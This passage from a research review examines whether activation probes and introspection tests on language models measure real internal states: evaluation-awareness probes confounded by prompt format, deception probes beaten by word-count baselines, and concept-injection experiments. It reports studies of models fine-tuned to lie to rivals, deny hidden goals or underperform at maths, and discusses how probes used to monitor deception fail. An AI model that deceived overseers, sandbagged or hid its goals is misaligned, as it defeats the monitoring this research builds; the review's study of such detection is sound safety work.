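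Noël trained a classifier to tell test prompts from deployment prompts by counting words, without using a language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it had not seen. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, while "write", "message" and "me" pointed to deployment. Nguyen and colleagues had checked two surface cues, prompt length and the number of special characters, which reached only 0.584 and 0.598. They concluded that their probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation, but their checks missed most of the difference in wording between the two sets of prompts.

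The classifier's success shows that a high score on these prompts is weak evidence of awareness, since any direction that responds to multiple-choice format will do well. It doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording, because the classifier learned from this dataset's labels, while the probes come from separate questions and score much lower.

Noël also measured how well a direction can score when it contains no consistent information about evaluation. Like the control tasks described earlier, this test keeps the procedure and scrambles the labels. For each question i in Manek's set, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations for the two answers. The real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. For the control, Noël multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging:

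d = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

The control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published distances from 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 with one of Noël's prompt layouts and 0.203 with the other.

Random directions score this high for three reasons. First, multiple-choice questions and user requests differ in so many ways that most directions separate them a little. Noël found an average AUROC of about 0.60 for random directions at a single layer. Second, the score is measured as distance from 0.5, so a direction that separates the two groups in reverse also counts. Third, each direction is scored at its best layer, which gives it dozens of chances to score high. Nguyen and colleagues had reported only 0.517 for a random probe, but they tested it at one layer and didn't search for its best layer as they had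 for the real probe.

When a probe's score fails to beat such a control, the model may still have evaluation awareness, but the score can't establish that it does. Noël found the same problem when repeating the comparison with directions for refusing harmful requests. Across both concepts, only three of 11 combinations of model and concept beat their controls by two standard deviations.

### Choices that nobody writes down

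A published description of a probe leaves many small decisions open. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring program, all consistent with the published method. The versions differed in choices such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, and which character marks the end of a line. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other source. At one stage of the project, changing only the line-ending character reversed the sign of a main result.

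A probe's score also depends on the layout of the prompt. Manek's published code contains two layouts, with no record of which produced the published numbers. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published distance was 0.211. The scrambled controls averaged 0.148 with one layout and 0.206 with the other, so the model's score is either about two standard deviations above the controls or indistinguishable from them. One of the four models passed at two standard deviations with one layout, and two of the other three passed with the other. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates (the standard text that marks who is speaking) on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default template gave a much higher AUROC than the alternatives.

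The 27.5% could have been larger or smaller if Noël had chosen a different dozen variants. Noël could still reproduce the published scores of three of Manek's four smaller Qwen models to within 0.002, after working out three unstated conventions. This was possible only because Manek had released the code and the directions.

### Did wording cause the disagreement?

Noël attributes the opposite trends in the two earlier studies to wording because both correlations lie within the range that the 36 pairs produced. This argument is weak, since a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would contain almost any result. A more direct objection is that both groups say they took their questions, unmodified, from the same set of 203 that Nguyen and colleagues had released. The choice of questions therefore can't have contributed to the opposite trends, although differences in template or layout might have.

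The choice of models is a likelier explanation. The main analyses of the two studies have no model in common. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family, citing reports that its training data contained benchmark questions. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with size and that some peaked in late layers, as Manek also found. In both studies, the score for the largest Qwen2.5 model peaks at its second layer. The two groups therefore largely agree on the one family they both tested, and the upward trend comes partly from leaving that family out.

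It is unclear whether the exclusion was justified. Contamination is a property of the model, so it should inflate an affected model's scores under any framing, but Noël found that the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 pairs. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, but part of the check compared multiple-choice questions with ordinary text, which differ for reasons other than memorisation.

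The upward trend survived the one correction that Noël could apply. Picking the best layer could inflate the scores of deeper models more than those of shallow ones. Noël estimated the inflation at 30% of the typical reported distance, but it hardly grew with size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation only from +0.600 to +0.561. The comparison with scrambled directions would be a much harder test, but it would require running all 15 models again. There is also a more basic problem: the layers and items appear to be swapped in two of the score files that the earlier groups released, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël took no position and contacted both groups.

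Manek's other main finding, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, held up less well. The AUROC is often nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically varied across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%. The shift may be real, but the position of a single peak is too unstable to establish it.

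### How far Noël's own numbers can be trusted

The main estimates come from four models in one family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Even in the simplest case, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from four values runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. The 0.8% share and the reliability of 0.018 could therefore be far off, as Noël acknowledges.

Noël then repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models:

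| Models | Correlations with size | Share positive | Variance due to model | Reliability, one framing | σ²(mf) / σ²(mi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (4) | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 (6) | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 (4) | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

(The reliability for Qwen2.5 differs from the earlier 0.018 because Noël recalculated it to make the rows comparable.)

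In all three families, framings could reverse the trend, they mattered more than items in ranking the models, and one framing was never enough for a reliable ranking. The sizes of these effects differed between families. The model's share of the variance was 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, though with so few models some of that difference could be chance. In every family, most framings gave a positive trend, including five out of six in OLMo-2. This offers some support for the idea that scores tend to rise with model size.

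Kishore warns that a rewording that changes what is being measured is a different instrument. A safety trial under human supervision and a leaderboard are different kinds of test, and a model might well represent them differently. Some of the variation that Noël treats as measurement error could therefore be real differences between several kinds of awareness. Noël could check this by adding paraphrases of each framing. If paraphrases of the leaderboard framing produce similar scores to one another but different scores from paraphrases of the safety trial, the term "evaluation awareness" is too broad. If scores vary as much between paraphrases of one framing as between framings, the measurement is unstable. Either result would weaken published claims about awareness in general, because they relied on one set of questions.

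Noël is unusually open about analysis choices that went wrong. When a test of whether the sign of each slope was repeatable failed its threshold, Noël changed both the test and the threshold after seeing the data, and the conclusion reversed. Noël reports this and bases the paper's conclusion on the correlation between slopes instead. Noël also withdrew a recommendation about which layers to search after it failed a test on new framings, and declined to use a reliability of 0.64 obtained by adding a fourth model family, because that family contained only very small models.

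### Benchmark format as a rival explanation

Noël showed that word counts separate the usual scoring prompts, but did not show which features of a prompt a probe responds to. Devbunova (2026) tested one candidate feature, the rigid layout of benchmark questions, on Llama-3.1-8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* The experiment crossed a prompt's source (a test or ordinary use) with its format (benchmark or casual).

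Devbunova first trained probes in the usual way, on benchmark questions against casual user requests of matched length. Then a language model rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Training | Benchmark questions | Casual dialogue from a test | Casual user requests | User requests in benchmark format |
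|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe flagged nearly all the reformatted requests. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label, the false alarm rate fell to 7.2%.

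The result for the usual probe is convincing, though it comes from one model. It is less clear that the second probe found a representation of evaluation. Its training data came from four sources, which it could have learned to recognise. For example, a language model wrote all the reformatted requests, while people wrote most of the real benchmark questions, so a probe could separate the two by style. The "casual dialogue from a test" consists of opening lines of conversations from a dialogue-reasoning dataset, which may contain nothing that suggests a test to the model. To rule out recognition of sources, Devbunova would have to try the second probe on prompts from datasets not used to train it.

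It is also debatable whether the usual probe made a mistake on the reformatted requests. People rarely send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, so a model could reasonably infer from that layout that it is being tested. A probe that detected this inference would flag the same prompts as one that detected only the layout.

The choice of training contrast can change the conclusions researchers draw from a probe about safety tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 94% to 100% of the prompts in two sets of deception tests as test-like, and they warned that such tests may look artificial to models. Both of Devbunova's probes classified each of 920 prompts from two other safety benchmarks as ordinary use. The models and benchmarks differed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the probes' classifications can't be taken to show whether a model itself represents a prompt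 as a test.

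## Telling an internal state apart from the text that accompanies it

Devbunova's first probe responded to the layout of a question, which is visible in the text. Measures of lying face the same problem because a dishonest transcript usually differs from an honest one in its wording as well as in what the model represented as true. A probe that separates the two could be using either difference.

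### Latent knowledge and its critics

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-no question twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No". It then fits a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises the average of

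(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Adding a prefix full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

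*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this formula can't single out knowledge. For any yes-no property of a question, setting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 where the property holds, and the reverse where it doesn't, makes both terms zero, the best possible score. In practice the method finds whichever property is most prominent in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, while many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

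Human labels don't solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about several topics and tested them on scientific facts. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on the original facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe unaffected by the negation would have scored about 18%, so the negation seems to have only partly affected these probes. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would coincide with truth in such datasets, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks".

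### What the words alone give away

A simple check is to train a second classifier on the text alone and compare its score with the probe's. Researchers often use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to common ones. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applied this check to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The TF-IDF classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.88 on two sets of Llama responses, and 0.91 and 0.97 on two sets of Gemma responses. The activation probes scored only 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma.

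How much a probe improves on word counts varies with the model and the property. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about 15 percentage points more accurate than word counts, but a probe on Falcon-H1R was less accurate than word counts. The paper suggests that Falcon's signal lies in a part of the network that the probe did not cover, but Falcon may instead have no signal beyond the words. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word counts alone detect toxicity and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. Word counts did worse than activations on sentiment (0.83 compared with 0.97) because the meaning of a phrase like "not bad" depends on how its words combine.

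*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of text and activations for detecting lies. It used transcripts in which four models judged whether statements were true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A classifier that received only the question and the reply, as word counts, had AUROCs from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Adding the activations of one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

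*Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on honest transcripts that look deceptive, in which models were being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating a deceptive line for someone else. The probes often wrongly flagged these as deceptive. This is good evidence that they do not isolate an intention to deceive, but weaker evidence that they respond only to wording, because a sarcastic model produces a statement it could recognise as false, and a probe for falsehood might reasonably flag it.

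Some methods replace the score with a description. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives the activations of a target model and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation at a time into the verbaliser, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser on all the activations of a layer. In a typical task, the target processes a text about the United States and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave an untuned copy of the model the original text and no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks:

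| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

So a verbaliser can do well on this benchmark without revealing anything about the target beyond its input. Li and colleagues then trained the target on facts about invented people that the verbaliser had not seen, and both methods scored zero. After they trained the verbaliser on the same kind of facts, accuracy rose to between 15% and 47%, depending on the method and question. But accuracy was similar (12% to 50%) when only the verbaliser had been trained on the facts. A faithful verbaliser should have failed in that case, so the answers apparently came from the verbalisers' own training. Both models are small, and larger verbalisers may do better. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalisers on inputs to which the two models would give different answers.

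### When an input-only baseline is unfair

These results support a general rule of reporting a probe's score next to that of a baseline that receives only the input. But the comparison always depends on what the baseline receives and how capable it is, because a language model computes its activations from its text. Anyone with an exact copy of the model could predict from the text whatever a probe predicts from the activations.

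A baseline that receives less text than the model makes the probe look too good. Goyal and colleagues withheld the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) from their text classifier, although the model had processed it. Every lie in their main dataset followed an instruction to deceive, so a classifier that could read the instruction would have detected them all. They acknowledge that the activations may partly reflect that instruction. Their tests on other kinds of lies support this, because the average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For Llama, the AUROC fell least in a game where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. It fell to 0.49 where the model lied by choosing a different answer in response to a user's harmful intent.

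A weak text classifier also inflates a probe's advantage. A classifier based on word counts can't determine whether "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, so a probe may beat it only because the model encodes geographical facts. Having less training data also weakens the classifier. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of word counts for toxicity fell from 0.904 to 0.836 when the number of labelled examples dropped from about 5,000 to 500.

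The comparison can also be unfair to the probe. If the text classifier is trained on labelled examples of the test data while the probe is trained on another dataset, only the classifier can learn the quirks of the test data. A large language model used as a baseline may be able to answer every question correctly, and so flag false statements that the probed model represents as true. Some internal states also show in the text. If a model writes "You're absolutely right" whenever it gives in to a user, word counts will detect sycophancy almost perfectly, whether or not a probe has detected an internal state. A tie therefore leaves open whether there is an internal state, as it did with Noël's scrambled directions.

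A fairer baseline gets all the text the model received, the same training examples, and a comparable ability to interpret them. Researchers could meet these conditions by training a probe on a different model's activations as that model reads the transcript. The AgentDecept probe, described earlier, was in effect such a baseline. The cleanest solution keeps the text the same while the state differs, so any baseline that uses only the input scores 0.5, which is chance.

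### When two labels always agree

A probe can also learn the wrong property when both candidate properties are inside the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite value. If a researcher trains a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same in every example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

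For example, suppose each activation has two coordinates, one for the secret bit (1 when the bit is 1, −1 when it is 0) and a stronger one for the prescribed answer (3 or −3). Subtracting the means for the two ally rows gives the direction (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). Across all four rows, the mean is (1, 0) when the bit is 1 and (−1, 0) when it is 0, so the direction is (2, 0).

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Score, ally rows only | Score, all four rows |
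|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

The ally-trained probe is perfect on allies but ranks the rival rows backwards, with an AUROC of 0 for truth and 1 for the prescribed answer. These two AUROCs always add up to 1 on rival rows because the labels are opposites. If the bit had been the stronger coordinate, the same procedure would have produced a probe that ranked the rival rows correctly, with the same accuracy on allies.

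Jayabahu's experiments came close to this extreme. A Gemma-2-9B model, trained by reward to play the game, lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. A reader who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. Jayabahu cites two studies in which deception probes had AUROCs of about 0.37, but does not claim that coinciding labels explain those results.

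The probes trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, so some of their advantage could come from having more data. A greater limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. That suggests the later layers contain a computed answer, but the models in this variant lied to rivals only some of the time.

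Jayabahu makes five recommendations:

- Train truth probes on deceptive as well as honest contexts, if labelled examples exist.
- When comparing prompts or models, report the scores of one fixed direction alongside those of probes refitted for each condition.
- Vary which symbol stands for which answer, so that a probe can't succeed by predicting the next token.
- Report how reliably the model lied or told the truth, separately for each true answer.
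- Choose token positions that match across chat templates, and give the uncertainty of every score.

The second recommendation comes from a test of 14 system prompts on a single Llama model. Refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while one fixed direction had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. The first recommendation is the hardest to follow, because a developer whose model has never been caught lying has no labelled lies to train on.

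### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

To test for belief directly, researchers need statements labelled as lies based on what the model believes, not on the text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why these are hard to obtain. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned an automatic response without intending to mislead anyone. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. Some prompts even seem to change what a model believes, in which case its false statement would be honest.

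Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours by fine-tuning two Qwen models. One assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also set tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. In 78% of such cases, the newer Qwen model used the gender it had been taught, and the older one did so in 60%.

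On these models, a standard deception probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell to 0.52, close to guessing, from 0.85 on prompted lies. A new probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on answers to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the drop came from poorly placed thresholds, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave it an advantage.

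In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results, the strongest evidence so far that a probe can detect more than the text. They count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once the pressure to deny it is removed, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts in which the conversation shows whether the model's last statement is false. The most flexible probe, a small transformer, combines activations from six layers and many tokens. To score a reply, they usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference between the two scores.

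They then ran three tests in which, they argue, the transcript alone can't reveal the lie:

| Test | Evidence of belief | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a hint to a different answer | Same answer in 10 of 10 attempts without the hint | Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 | Near 1 from Qwen3.5-9B up |
| Political censorship | The model's training should have taught it the facts | Six, including Qwen3.5-397B | At least 0.98, except for the smallest |
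| Denying a hidden goal | Fine-tuning taught the model the goal | Eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 to 0.997, median 0.908 |

The first two tests are easier than this description suggests. In the hint test, the honest and deceptive answers both came from prompts that contained the hint, so a reader could probably tell them apart by checking whether each answer matched the hint. In the censorship test, another language model labelled the answers by reading them, so an informed reader could do the same. The result is useful for the developer Hollinsworth and colleagues had in mind, who has only censored models to use as monitors. But censored answers may also share an official tone, and a probe could respond to that.

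The result of the hidden-goal test is much harder to explain by wording. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, and the denial was false for one and true for the other. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which no classifier could do from the text.

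Fine-tuning could instead explain the result. Each model had learned to deny its own goal, so its activations on that topic may differ because the denial is well rehearsed. Testing a model that had learned the same denials without acquiring the goal would help separate these explanations. A probe may also be unnecessary. The probability that the model gave to admitting a lie, relative to denying it, had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908. This still supports the view that the model contains information missing from the transcript.

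The failures are harder to interpret. The probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it, and they found that the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They trained another model to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers only. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. Both explanations are plausible, and the added example tests the first. However, if researchers can reclassify a missed lie as an honest answer, the probe's misses are no longer evidence against it.

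To avoid this, researchers need evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. Cooney and colleagues point out that gathering such evidence is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method already detects. If a model's belief never showed in its reasoning, answers or behaviour, researchers could not label its lies.

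## Putting a known concept into a model and asking whether it notices

Researchers can avoid this labelling problem by creating the internal state themselves. In concept injection, they add a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. They know which concept they injected and in which runs, so they can mark the answers without inferring what the model believes.

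*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), from Anthropic, used this method to test whether Claude models can introspect, that is, accurately report their own internal states. Other groups have since tried the experiment on open-weight models, whose activations anyone can alter. They mostly agree that some models detect injections more often than chance, but disagree about why.

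### Lindsey's experiment

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Do the same for 100 other words and subtract their average. The result is the concept vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
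3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the concept vector to the activations at the same layer, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8.
4. Have another model grade the reply. A success must be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept. A reply that mentions bread first and claims the detection afterwards fails, because the model could have inferred the answer from its own words.

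Lindsey used 50 concepts and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials without an injection, the models produced no false positives.

Zero false alarms in 100 trials doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

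p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The data are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The control trials all used the same prompt, so this bound applies only to that prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 replies under injection suggested any awareness of the injection.

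The 20% success rate has a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%, and the rate is probably a little too high because Lindsey chose the best setting. Luck is still very unlikely to explain the result, since a guessing model would have to claim a detection and then name the right word.

Adding a concept vector to a model provides causal evidence that a probe cannot. The prompt stays the same and the researcher decides which trials get the vector, so a difference in the answers must be an effect of the vector. It remains uncertain how the vector changes the answers, and whether a model that can report an artificial disturbance can also report states that arise on their own.

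Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the model describes its state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** this influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it.

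The last criterion excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because a vector pushes it towards that word. Lindsey did not demonstrate this criterion directly. The indirect argument is that an impulse to say "bread" doesn't alone answer a yes-no question about injections, so the model must have taken some further step.

### A general push towards "yes"

A simpler explanation for the answer "Yes, it's about bread" combines two effects that require no self-knowledge. Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, and it is known to make a model more likely to write about the vector's concept.

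Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 other questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of yes answers did not rise.

This control is weaker than it looks, because an injection can strongly favour "yes" without changing any answers. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the chance of "yes" rather than "no" depends on the gap between their logits. Suppose an injection raises that gap by 3 on every question. If the gap was −10, the chance of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, too small a change to notice in 50 trials. If it was −4, the chance rises from 1.8% to 27%. The same injection could therefore change many answers about injected thoughts without changing answers to obvious factual questions. A fairer test compares the changes in the logit gap for the two kinds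 of question.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Detecting the Disturbance*, using Llama-3.1-8B with eight layers and five injection strengths. Injecting at the first layer with the greatest strength gave an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3%, but it raised the gap about equally on the question about injected thoughts (by 3.19) and on factual questions (by 3.22). Across all 40 settings, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. The 97.3% was measured relative to the model's usual gap of −3.96, so the average gap after the injection was about −0.77, which still favoured "no".

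Such close agreement between unrelated questions is surprising, and a check by another group would be useful. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a follow-up on the same model, reports the same result but acknowledges that the problem may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. They measured the ratio of "yes" to "no" at intermediate layers in trials where the models denied any injection. The ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. On simple factual questions, injection lowered the ratio, so it can't be shifting the ratio by the same amount on every question.

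It is harder to rule out that the injection pushes the model towards yes only on questions of this type. Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording about injected thoughts but asked Qwen whether another model had received one, whether it now felt as though it had hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen reported injections into another model as often as into itself. At others, it reported its own more often, and Lederman and Mahowald regard the detection there as real. Even at one of these better settings, Qwen claimed to feel hands on 29% of coherent trials and said Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16.3%. Qwen's raw detection rate is therefore evidence of introspection only to the extent that it exceeds rates like these.

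Another of Lindsey's experiments avoids yes-no answers. Lindsey asked a Claude model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model usually said it was an accident. It more often said it had meant the word if Lindsey had injected the vector for bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the vector during the later question did not have a similar effect. A general push towards agreement would not explain why the timing matters. However, this experiment tests whether a model consults its earlier activations, not whether it notices something strange in them.

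### Asking where the injection is

Researchers can also avoid the problem with yes-no questions by injecting a vector into one of several numbered sentences and asking the model which one. Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose "yes" answers Hahami and colleagues had explained away, identified the right sentence out of ten up to 88% of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers. A push towards "yes" would not help the model choose the right sentence, so these results need another explanation.

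The model might just be detecting text that seems out of place. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests this with ten candidate tokens instead of sentences. All three models tested located injections more often than the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting its vector, accuracy stayed low.

How impressive localisation is depends on how easy the information is to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. At each stage they injected a vector into one of nine sentences, asked the model which, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt:

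| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even an untrained network therefore carries a trace of the disturbed sentence to the end of the prompt, much as a random BERT preserves information about the words it reads. In a second experiment, without instructions or a question, the trace was still detectable in random networks 256 tokens after the list ended. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate an injection by reading a shallow signal, and that success provides little evidence about its ability to report other parts of its computation.

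The same figures show that a model can contain the signal without using it to answer. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe identified the right sentence almost every time while the model's answers were still at chance, so later training must have taught the model to use some such signal. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled trials while the model was given none. The result also depends on the layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

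### Noticing something without knowing what

A model might detect that its activations are abnormal without identifying the injected concept. It would then answer "yes" because of that detection, but would name the concept only because the vector was still steering its output.

Lederman and Mahowald argue for this account. They injected 821 concepts into each of two models. Averaged over injection strengths, detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama, but Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as 9.5% and 5.8%.

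Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the vector stood for. If a model had partly detected the concept, its errors should have been related to it, such as "toast" for "bread".

Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming it:

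- **Priming:** they had the model appear to say the concept word before the question. At the layer where this helped Qwen most, correct naming rose by 17.7 percentage points. The largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 points.
- **Stopping early:** they removed the vector once the prompt ended. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
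- **Timing:** Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply. Correct ones took about 15 words for one injection layer and 43 for another, as if the steering needed time to overcome the default guess.

This is good evidence that in Qwen, naming the concept depends largely on continued steering. It also affects how to read Lindsey's 20%. Most of the evidence for introspection is the model's "yes", even though naming the right concept makes a success look more impressive. Lindsey similarly described the naming as unsurprising once a model has noticed an injection.

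Models notice some vectors far more often than others, so "content-agnostic" would be misleading if it suggested otherwise. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured a detection rate of 97% for "Trees" and 0% for "Monuments" in Gemma3-27B. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The model noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at the highest strength, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. What a vector represents, or at least its direction, clearly affects whether the model notices it, even if the model's report conveys little about which vector it was.

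### Two conditions for introspection

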